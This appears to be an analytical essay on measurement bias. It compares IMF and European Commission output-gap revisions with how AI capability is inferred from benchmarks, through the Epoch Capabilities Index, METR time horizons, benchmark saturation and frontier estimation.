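When the IMF revises an output gap from −2% to zero and GDP is unchanged, it has lowered its estimate of potential by about 2%. So if the later estimates are right, the table implies that the IMF initially overestimated potential. Its real-time estimates never put France or Italy above potential in these 24 years. Only about a sixth of its revisions for euro-area countries made the gap more negative. The pattern was already present from 1994 to 2004, so the 2008 crisis does not explain it.

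*What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Output Gaps?* (Barkema, Gudmundsson and Mrkaic, 2020) found a similar pattern for a wider group of European countries. The average gap was −1.07% in real time, −0.79% a year later and −0.24% in the final estimates.

Kangur and colleagues traced the revisions mainly to optimistic forecasts and to judgement. IMF economists add five years of forecasts to the data before they estimate the current trend, which reduces the end-point problem. But they forecast the most likely outcome, which is rarely a recession. Because recessions do sometimes happen, the forecasts are too optimistic on average and raise the estimate of potential. This made the real-time gap about 0.7 points too negative. Through judgement, the economists also set potential almost 1 point higher than the multivariate filter would have with the same data and forecasts. Kangur and colleagues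 could not always tell which method the economists had used, so "judgement" here includes any difference between that method and the multivariate filter. Revisions to the GDP data contributed less than 0.2 points.

These results show that the IMF revised its estimates in a predictable direction, but not that the later estimates were correct. The final estimates of the output gap average close to zero largely because the methods behind them push the average towards zero. In the 2022 version of their paper, Aiyar and Voigts give the extreme example of a method that always estimates the same gap, whatever happens to the economy. Its estimates would never need revising, so it would look perfect if judged by the size of its revisions.

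Suppose output averages 99 and true potential is 100. Economists first estimate potential at 101 and later lower their estimate to 99. Someone who treated the later estimate as true would conclude that the first was 2 too high. In fact, the first was 1 too high and the later one is 1 too low.

Something like this may have happened in Europe. In the 11 euro-area countries with complete data, the real-time gaps averaged about −1.6%, while the 2017 estimates for the same years averaged about −0.4%. The real-time average is more negative than the long-run average gap in either version of Aiyar and Voigts's model (−1.0% or −0.5%), so the first estimates of potential were probably too high even if their theory is right. This is uncertain because the period includes the 2008 crisis and the euro-area debt crisis, which may have made the true average gap unusually large.

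Kangur and colleagues also compared the gaps with inflation, which does not depend on later revisions. Inflation stayed around or just below 2% in many countries while the IMF estimated large negative gaps, so there was probably less slack than the IMF believed. The real-time gaps also did little to explain inflation, whereas the final gaps were clearly related to it.

That relationship is good evidence that the final gaps rise and fall at the right times, but it is little evidence about their average level. If every gap were 1 point lower, a regression of inflation on the gap would have a different constant but the same slope and fit. Kangur and colleagues defend a zero average partly because it gives budget rules a stable anchor. That makes a zero average desirable, but it doesn't show that economies have one.

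### Errors in both directions

Real-time estimates are so unreliable that a bias of half a point or a point can be hard to notice. *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2001) applied eight methods to the US data available in each quarter from the mid-1960s to 1997, then compared the results with estimates from the data available in 2000.

The revisions were about as large as the gaps. For five of the eight methods, the real-time gap had the opposite sign from the final estimate more than 40% of the time. An estimate that was too high in one quarter was also usually too high in the next. Orphanides and van Norden found that most of the error came from estimating a trend at the end of a series, and less from revisions to GDP figures. They regard the revisions to the gap as a lower limit on the true errors, because the final estimates have errors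 too.

Adding inflation did not help in real time, because estimates of how closely inflation follows the gap changed a lot as new data arrived. This tempers Aiyar and Voigts's finding that the multivariate filter does better in deep slumps. Their simulation covered 100,000 years, while economists usually have a few decades of data.

Some of the errors in Orphanides and van Norden's study were overestimates of potential. Around business cycle peaks, all eight methods underestimated how far output was above potential. American growth slowed after 1973, and models that assumed a constant long-run growth rate took years to reflect the change, so economists using them had to lower their estimates of potential repeatedly. A lasting acceleration in growth would cause such models to underestimate potential.

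After the 2008 crisis, the European Commission seems to have made errors in both directions within a few years. *Potential Output Pessimism and Austerity in the European Union* (Kuang and Mitra, 2019) cites a European Central Bank paper on output gaps for 2007. For nine countries, including Spain, Italy and France, economists at the time estimated that the 2007 gap was negative, but by 2014 they estimated that it had been positive. The later estimates imply that they had put potential output too high just before the crash.

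During the slump that followed, the error went the other way:

| Spain's output gap | Estimated in spring 2012 | Estimated in spring 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | −3.8% | −5.5% |
| 2012 | −4.4% | −7.5% |
| 2013 | −3.6% | −8.3% |

Kuang and Mitra conclude that the Commission gave too much weight to the latest data. They fitted a simple model of learning to its revisions and found that the Commission behaved as if it gave growth 20 years earlier about 6% as much weight as current growth. In their model, about 70% would have been better. But new data may not explain the whole revision for Spain, because in 2014 the Commission also changed how it estimated normal unemployment.

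### Can a recession lower potential output?

Estimates of potential output may fall after a recession because potential output itself has fallen. Economists call this lasting damage *hysteresis*. People who are out of work for years may lose skills, and firms that cut research and investment may be less productive later. If so, the estimates are less biased downward than they appear.

If the recession in the five-year example permanently lowers true potential output from 100 to 99 starting in the third year, output is 3 below potential at the bottom of the recession and 1 above it in the last year. The fitted line is still too low, but by 0.6 on average instead of 1.2.

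There is some direct evidence for such damage. Kangur and colleagues cite research by Blanchard and others on recessions that followed deliberate attempts to reduce inflation. These recessions can be attributed to weak demand more clearly than most, because policy caused them and nothing had reduced the economy's capacity beforehand. Almost two thirds of them led to lower output in the long run. Barkema and colleagues cite Cerra and Saxena, who argue that downturns tend to do permanent damage, which would make output gaps very hard to measure or interpret.

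Coibion and colleagues consider the evidence that weak demand permanently lowers GDP scant, since most studies of interest-rate and spending shocks are consistent with no permanent effect. But their own finding of a large American output gap cannot show whether it does, because Blanchard and Quah's technique assumes that demand has no permanent effect. If weak demand did lasting damage, the technique would either attribute the fall in potential to another cause or misjudge the size of the gap.

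Aiyar and Voigts leave hysteresis, the lasting damage a slump does to potential output, out of their model. They argue that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if this damage exactly cancelled the bias from the asymmetry. That is reasonable, but the damage could make the bias too small to matter without cancelling it exactly. Their warning against circular reasoning is more convincing. A filter lowers estimated potential after a long slump whether or not there has been any damage, so economists cannot use falling estimates as evidence of damage. They need other evidence, such as records of what happened to particular workers and firms.

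Hysteresis also complicates the meaning of potential output. The economist Fabio Ghironi, whom Bruegel cites, asks whether estimates should allow for policies that could undo some of the damage. An economy may be unable to produce more this year but able to recover its lost capacity over the next ten. A correct estimate of what it can produce now would then be too low as a guide to what it could eventually produce.

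### The dispute over "nonsense" output gaps

These questions were argued over publicly in 2019, mainly because EU budget rules rely on estimated output gaps. Robin Brooks, an economist at the Institute of International Finance (an association of financial firms), started a social media campaign against what he called "nonsense" gaps. He and his colleague Greg Basile pointed out that German GDP per person had grown by more than 10% since 2007 while Spain's had barely changed, yet official bodies estimated roughly the same gap for both countries. They also argued that Italian inflation was too low for an economy with so little estimated slack.

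Brooks and Basile allowed for lasting damage from the crisis. In their alternative estimates, potential dropped permanently by 5% in 2008, then grew at half its earlier rate in Portugal, a third in Italy and Spain, and a tenth in Greece. These assumptions were rough, but the gaps were still much larger than the official ones. Philipp Heimberger, another critic, compared 13 euro-area countries with their pre-crisis paths. The further a country's GDP had fallen short of its path, the more the Commission had lowered its estimate of potential, and the relationship was almost exact. One would expect such a close match if estimated potential simply follows GDP, though severe and lasting damage could also produce it.

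Marco Buti, then head of the Commission's economics department, and several colleagues replied in VoxEU's *Potential output and EU fiscal surveillance* that inflation is a poor guide to slack because cheap oil and imports can also keep it low. They attributed Italy's slow growth to structural problems such as falling productivity, weak investment and a shrinking working-age population. Over 20 years, they wrote, actual and potential growth had both been about three times as high in Germany as in Italy, so it was natural for the two countries to have similar average output gaps.

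This last point is a weak defence of the estimates. The Commission's filters push every country's average gap towards zero, so Germany and Italy would have similar average gaps even if Italy's true potential were much higher than estimated.

The Commission's economists also had statistical evidence from colleagues, who had combined seven indicators of the business cycle, including unemployment, firms' use of capacity, and inflation, into one signal. For four countries, including Germany and Italy, this signal moved closely with the Commission's estimate of the output gap from 2000 to 2018. The result supports the timing of the estimated booms and slumps. But analysts usually measure such signals relative to their own averages. If they did so here, the comparison cannot show whether the estimated gap is too high throughout. Buti and his colleagues acknowledged that inflation and the trade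 position, taken alone, would have suggested a significant negative gap in the euro area in 2018, when the Commission estimated a small positive one.

The critics replied in *"Output Gap Nonsense" and the EU's Fiscal Rules*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, that the Commission's economists had not addressed their main complaint, that the Commission regularly lowers its estimates of potential when growth is weak. Their most striking example was Spain, where the Commission put the "structural" unemployment rate at around 20% in 2012 and 2013, almost as high as actual unemployment. Taken literally, this meant that policies to raise spending could put very few of Spain's unemployed back to work without making wages grow faster.

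Inflation data also give the critics some support. Kuang and Mitra cite a study by Jarociński and Lenza that compared several models of the euro area. The model that best predicted inflation implied an output gap of about −6% in 2014, twice as large as the official estimates. This evidence will not persuade anyone who shares the Commission economists' doubts about inflation as a guide to the gap.

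Economists have not settled how large Europe's output gaps are. İpek and Kısacıkoğlu (2025) estimated the euro area's gap with a range of statistical models and compared the results with official institutions' estimates. The models gave mostly similar dates for the economy's peaks and troughs but different levels of potential output, and their estimates of the gap's size differed from the institutions'. An estimate of potential output that was a percentage point too low throughout would still give the same dates for the peaks and troughs.

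## How is a model's capability inferred from many benchmark scores?

Economists who estimate potential output start with one long series, GDP. AI researchers instead have scores on many benchmarks, most of which stop separating the best models within a few years, and few models have been tested on all the same ones. Researchers therefore need a common measure before they can fit a trend or look for a ceiling. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale with no natural units. The evaluation group METR uses a single set of tasks and measures capability in hours of human work.

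### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped curve from item response theory. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. It is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can probably answer most of them.

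Item response theory has a version with the same two parameters, but it uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues use average scores on whole benchmarks, because question-level results are often unavailable. They acknowledge that, as a result, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the index, although the data would be the same.

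A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. This works because some models are tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model A scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Since σ(2.2) is 90% and σ(−1.4) is 20%, the hard benchmark must be 3.6 units harder. Model B was tested only on the hard one and scored 60%, which puts its capability about 1.8 units above A's. The formula then predicts that B would score about 98% on the easy benchmark.

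Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which used a consistent set-up. Others came from outside sources, which generally did not use the same scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) for every model.

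The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The public index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts the method and gives the model Kimi K2.7 a capability of 0.

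On average, the fitted formula accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The ranking of models also depends little on which benchmarks are used. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch's index with one built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. This is good evidence about which models are better than others, but it is little evidence of whether both indexes are too low, since indexes built from tests with equally weak elicitation would still agree.

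### What weak elicitation does to the index

On a benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 1, a model of capability 2 should score σ(1), or 73%. If the testers use a poor prompt and the model scores only 60%, its inferred capability is about 1.4, because σ(0.4) is about 60%. On Ho and colleagues' scale, this underestimate of 0.6 equals slightly more than a year of progress at the frontier.

Using many benchmarks protects against occasional mistakes of this kind. If the model took ten such benchmarks and the testers used a poor prompt on only one, its inferred capability would be 1.93. Adding benchmarks doesn't help if the testers under-elicit the model every time.

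If weak elicitation lowers every model's effective capability by 0.6 on every benchmark, the observed scores are σ(α_b (C_m − 0.6 − D_b)). The formula fits these scores just as well, because models that are 0.6 less capable produce the same scores as benchmarks that are 0.6 harder. The gaps between models and the yearly growth are also unchanged. The error can't be detected from the index, because its zero point is arbitrary and there is no correct level to compare it with. Similarly, lowering every estimated output gap by a point would not weaken its relationship with inflation.

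| Where elicitation falls short | How it appears in the index |
|---|---|
| One model, one benchmark | A score below the prediction |
| One model, every benchmark | A less capable model |
| Every model, one benchmark | A harder benchmark |
| Every model, every benchmark, by the same amount | Not at all |

A shortfall produces a visible misfit only if it is confined to particular pairs of models and benchmarks. Even then, the model may just be bad at that kind of task.

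Shortfalls that change over time also distort the estimated growth rate. If two successive models have capabilities of 2 and 3 but testers under-elicit them by 0.2 and 0.6, their inferred capabilities are 1.8 and 2.4, and the index shows growth of 0.6 instead of 1. If testers got better at elicitation between the two models, the index would show too much growth. Researchers need to test the same model with stronger and weaker elicitation to find out which has happened.

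### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it measures time horizons. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. It then runs the model several times on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

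probability of success = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the task's length and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For example, if h is four hours and β is 0.6 (using natural logarithms), the model should complete about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of sixteen-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

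A horizon of four hours therefore doesn't mean that the model can reliably do whatever a person can do in four hours, or that the model itself works for four hours. METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge of the project, so its task lengths are closer to the time a new contractor would need than to the time an experienced employee would.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR's time-horizon method is also an application of item response theory, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas METR bases it on how long tasks take people. An estimated horizon can therefore be too short in absolute terms, because it is measured in human time, while the level of an index like Epoch's is arbitrary.

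Suppose the model in the example could complete 50% of four-hour tasks with better prompting, but completes only 40% in METR's set-up. Its measured horizon would be about two hours, half the true one. If the same thing happened with every model, all the measured horizons would be half their true length, but they would double just as often. Nobody could detect the problem from the success rates alone.

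METR tries to prevent this by choosing a scaffold for each model on a small separate set of tasks and checking that the model had enough room to work. But the choice of scaffold can still affect the result. When METR (2026) moved to new testing software in January, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Part of this is random variation, but o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly better under the old system, and METR thought that system's scaffold had probably elicited slightly more from them.

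The two methods largely agree on which models are stronger. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Their conversion implies that a horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability. If weak elicitation lowered a model's estimated capability by a moderate 0.6 units, its predicted horizon would be too short by a factor of about nine.

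### How robust are the horizons?

The rate at which horizons double is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated both, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

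A uniform error of this kind largely cancels out of the growth rate, for the same reason that uniform under-elicitation does. Another error might not cancel, and ErnestScribbler could not test for it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. Horizons would then be too low mainly for the best models, and true growth would be faster than measured.

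The human times are less reliable for long tasks. METR's January 2026 suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people successfully on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. Individual times also vary widely. Alexander Barry calculated in a March research note (METR, 2026) that 80% of individual attempts take between about a third and three times the task's true length.

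This noise probably makes the highest horizons too long. Some tasks look long only because METR overestimated their length, and a model that completes them gets too much credit. Barry's rough correction reduced the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. METR also leaves out the times of people who gave up or got the task wrong, which makes horizons too short, because their failure suggests that the task was harder than the successful times imply. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

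The shape of the curve also allows results on short tasks to distort the estimate for long ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it occasionally failed very short tasks. When Barry replaced its results on all tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for a few surprising failures on short tasks, and a gentle slope also predicts more success on very long tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper, which lowered the horizon. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

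A few tasks can also lower a horizon estimate. The 2025 LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, and including those failures in the curve fit lowered its estimated horizon.

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR's confidence intervals allow for it and often extend by a factor of two in each direction. When Barry left out the tasks METR had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks of a kind the model is particularly good at. The horizon also depends on the field. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026)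 fitted METR's curve to a collection of mathematical programming problems and concluded that the horizons describe performance on that benchmark, not a fixed property of the model.

Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from AI results alone and found that the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve, instead of a straight line, better predicted success on tasks held out from the fitting.

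They found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 era and hardly changes the estimates for the strongest ones.

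Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, so METR's chart may be a good record of relative capability even where its minutes are misleading. But nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily beyond the longest tasks in the data. If it flattens again there, horizons would grow quickly without much gain in capability.

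### Why the highest estimates are the least certain

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one that no longer reliably separates the best models. The S-shaped curve shows why saturation makes capability hard to estimate. The table is for the benchmark with difficulty 1 and slope 1, assuming 200 independent questions.

| Capability | Expected score | Typical error in inferred capability |
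|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 98.2% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 99.3% | 0.87 |

Going from capability 1 to 2 adds 23 points to the score, while going from 5 to 6 adds one. Near the top of the score range, a couple of lucky or unlucky answers can therefore change the inferred capability a great deal, and so can weak elicitation. A five-point loss lowers the inferred capability by 0.2 units if the score should have been 50%, and by 1.3 units if it should have been 98%.

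Faulty questions bias capability estimates downward. If 3% of a benchmark's questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, a perfect model will score about 97%, and its inferred capability will be about 4.5, however capable it really is. Researchers can lower the curve's maximum to allow for this, but they need to know how many questions are faulty.

Changing the scale does not fix a test that is too easy. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that became too easy for the people taking it. When about a quarter of them had perfect scores, the rank correlation used to check estimates for the top fifth fell from about 0.55 to 0.28, and a scale with a fixed upper limit did no better than the usual one. Two people who answer every question correctly have identical results, so no formula can use those results to rank one above the other.

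The usual remedy is harder questions. But as *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues, questions far too hard for the best models are no more useful than questions far too easy for them, because a test also can't distinguish between models that all fail it. Few models do well on a hard benchmark when it is new, and Ho and colleagues think this leads their method to overestimate the benchmark's difficulty. A given score then implies more capability than it should, which could make estimates for the best models too high for a while.

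Some ways of handling uncertain estimates can instead make them too low. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates each model's capability to build a price index for AI services, moves its least precise estimates towards the level typical of models that entered the market around the same time. This is sensible on average, but it would understate the capability of an exceptional new model with few scores. Similarly, when GDP departs from its past path, a trend filter keeps its estimate of potential output closer to that path.

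Time-horizon estimates have the same problem for the most capable models. No task in METR's January suite takes more than 30 hours, so beyond that point these models' estimated success rates depend entirely on the assumed curve. By May 2026, METR was warning that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are getting harder to measure.

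Researchers may also be able to learn more from tasks that models already complete. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a judge to compare models' work in pairs on questions that strong models get right. This method did better than other ways of scoring, but its advantage was smaller on questions that even more of the strong models could answer. Long attempts at a programming task can differ a lot even if they all succeed, but short answers to a science question often leave the judge little to compare.

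### One number or several?

Both methods assume that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues call this a simplification, and there is considerable evidence that it is useful. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single component accounted for 79% of the variation in frontier models' scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) put the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The index also has some value for tasks unlike ordinary test questions. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), 24 models forecast events in simulated worlds, and in one world the rank correlation between their accuracy and Epoch's index was about 0.8.

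One possible explanation is that language models are all first trained to predict the next piece of text from the internet. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this shared training may affect performance on every benchmark more than differences in later training do.

But scores can rise together even if no single ability causes it. Among children aged five to fifteen, reading, arithmetic and running speed would be strongly correlated, because older children are better at all three. Newer and larger models likewise tend to be better at most things. Scores from a wide range of models will therefore produce a strong common factor, even if a developer could improve one skill without improving the others.

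The number of factors also depends on the tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation, while three explained 77%. One of the three was strictness in refusing requests, which a developer can change without making a model more capable. Studies of capability tests have also found different sets of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes one study that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling across 29 models, and another that found a general factor and a narrower one for reading, writing and knowledge across 591 models.

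The prediction errors of Ho and colleagues' index show that models specialise somewhat. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

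Specialisation matters more for a ceiling than for a ranking. Suppose there are two leading models, and each model's index is the average of its coding and vision capabilities.

| | Coding | Vision | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Model Q | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Best available | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The highest index value is 2.2, but someone who can choose a model for each task has a capability of 2.6 in both. The highest average cannot exceed the average of the highest values, and the two are equal only if one model is at least as good as the rest at everything. Such an index therefore tends to understate the ceiling at a given date, even if testers have elicited every model's full capability. The error is small when the leading models have similar strengths and grows as developers specialise.

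## How is the frontier inferred from the best past scores?

Researchers usually start from the best scores on record, because an average over models is a poor guide to the ceiling. The best score tends to fall short of what is possible when only a few models have been tested. But if the scores are noisy, the best one is probably a lucky one, so it overstates the ability of the model that achieved it.

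### The best of a few attempts

Suppose a developer's methods produce models whose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 80, and the developer trains nine. Their average score may come out above or below 40, but these errors cancel over many repetitions. The highest score can never be above 80 and will almost always be below it. Its expected value is

80 × 9/10 = 72

because nine random points divide the range into ten gaps of equal average length, and the highest point is one gap below the top. With 99 models, the expected best is 79.2. Training more models therefore raises the expected record even if the methods have not improved, while the expected average stays at 40.

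If the scores are known to be spread evenly between zero and the limit, multiplying the best of nine by 10/9 gives the limit on average. But scores may become rarer towards the limit, because the last few points require many good choices at once. If the limit is 80 and the frequency of scores falls in a straight line to zero there, the expected best of nine is only about 57, and multiplying by 10/9 raises it to 64. Nine scores are too few to show the shape of the distribution near its top, so there is no reliable general correction.

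Operations researchers have long drawn frontiers through the best performers they observe, for example to compare hospitals or police departments. One technique, data envelopment analysis, scores each organisation from 0 to 1. An organisation scores 1 if no other organisation, or weighted mix of them, does better with the same resources. *Assessing Resource-Performance Trade-off of Natural Language Models using Data Envelopment Analysis* (Zhou, Zachariah and colleagues, 2022) applies the technique to 14 language models, with resources such as training time as inputs and test performance as an output. A score of 1 compares a model only with the others in the sample. With exact data, the frontier is therefore too low wherever a better model could be built with the same resources but hasn't been.

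### Lucky results

Measured scores also contain luck. Suppose L equally good models each take a test G times, and the score from a single run typically varies by σ (its standard deviation). The best of the L average scores will exceed the models' true level by roughly

σ√(2 log L / G)

where log is the natural logarithm, as Fowler, Smith and colleagues show in *The Capability Frontier* (2026). With 21 models, ten runs each and a σ of 3 points, this is 2.3 points. The formula is a rough upper value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the exact figure is about 1.8 points. It is usually smaller still when some models are clearly worse than others, because they are unlikely to win by luck.

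Luck matters much more when someone picks the best model separately for each question. Suppose 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, and each tries it ten times. The highest score among them will average about 79%, which is 29 points above the model's true chance, while the formula gives a gap of 39 points.

Luck also comes from the choice of questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much this luck inflates the top score on public leaderboards. They drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on each sample. They then measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test, averaged this gap over 5,000 samples, and scaled it to the size of the full test.

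On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 entries shared the lead with 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Some of those seven may still have been real improvements, because luck had probably inflated the previous record too. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

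Running the same tasks again would not remove this kind of luck, but a test with four times as many tasks would roughly halve it.

A record score can be higher than the true score of the model that set it and still underestimate the limit. The table uses the same nine models, with true scores between 0 and 80, but includes random errors in their measured scores.

| Typical error in each score | Expected best measured score |
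|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| 10 points | 76 |
| 20 points | 85 |

The best of the nine true scores is 72 on average. With errors of 10 points, the record averages 76, which is 4 above the best true score and 4 below the ceiling of 80. With errors of 20 points, the record is on average above both. A record that contains luck can therefore be above or below the ceiling.

A simple way to remove the luck is to choose the winner using half of the data and score it on the other half. Xu and colleagues used this method to check their correction, and found that the correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method slightly understates the best model's score, because the model that wins on the first half is sometimes not the best one. It also doesn't account for models that nobody has trained yet.

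### A boundary near the top

Researchers can also ignore the single best score and estimate a level that only a small share of models exceed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models) and six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, the 98th percentile of scores, as an S-shaped function of training compute:

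boundary = y₀ + h σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve used for capability indices, not the standard deviation. C is the number of operations used to pretrain the base model, before any later training such as fine-tuning. The boundary rises from a floor of y₀ towards a plateau of y₀ + h. Because b cannot be negative, more compute never lowers the boundary.

An ordinary regression penalises errors above and below the curve equally, so its curve runs through the middle of the data. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted S-shaped curves of this kind to about 100 public models and predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of weaker models. Such curves are useful for predicting a model's typical score, but many models score above them.

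Zhang and colleagues instead used a lopsided penalty. Each point of distance adds 0.98 to the total for a model above the curve, but only 0.02 for a model below it. Raising the curve therefore lowers the total until only 2% of models are above it, when the 49 models below the curve for each one above add as much as that one subtracts (49 × 0.02 = 0.98). So the curve lacks the zero-mean property that pulls estimates of potential output towards the middle of past GDP.

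They had two main reasons for not fitting a curve to the highest scores. One was that some levels of compute have many more models than others, and a larger group tends to have a higher maximum even if its models are no better. In the example with scores spread evenly up to 80, going from nine models to 99 raises the expected maximum from 72 to 79.2, while the true 98th percentile stays at 78.4.

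A maximum also depends on a single model, which may be an outlier. One model built on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark and 48% on a mathematics benchmark. The next-best models built on the same base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but leaked test questions could produce such a spike. They found no clear evidence of leaks in a separate test on frontier models.

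### Does the boundary hold for later models?

Zhang and colleagues divided most of their data into four periods, from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and checked what share of the next period's models scored at or below it. If the boundary had not moved, the share should have been about 98%. It stayed within 2 points of that on four of the six benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark, and to a lesser extent on the instruction-following benchmark, more new models than expected scored above the old boundary.

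They also tested about 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, that were missing from the public leaderboard they had used. The old boundaries mostly stayed above the best new scores. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, where the boundary had risen mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

These results are good evidence that the boundary was fairly stable on four benchmarks, but a 2-point error can mean that 4% of new models are above the boundary instead of 2%, twice as many as intended. The share also does not measure how far above it they are. Across the six benchmarks, the S-shaped curve missed the intended share by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a curve that ignored compute, so including compute helped somewhat.

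The estimated boundaries for models pretrained with 10²⁴ operations were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated boundary |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning in several steps | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

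The mathematics figure already looks too low. Zhang and colleagues also estimated the boundary by model size and release date, and put it at 94% for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at the end of their data. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, takes about 10²⁴ operations. The 40-point gap between the two estimates is too large to dismiss, although they come from different curves and aren't strictly comparable.

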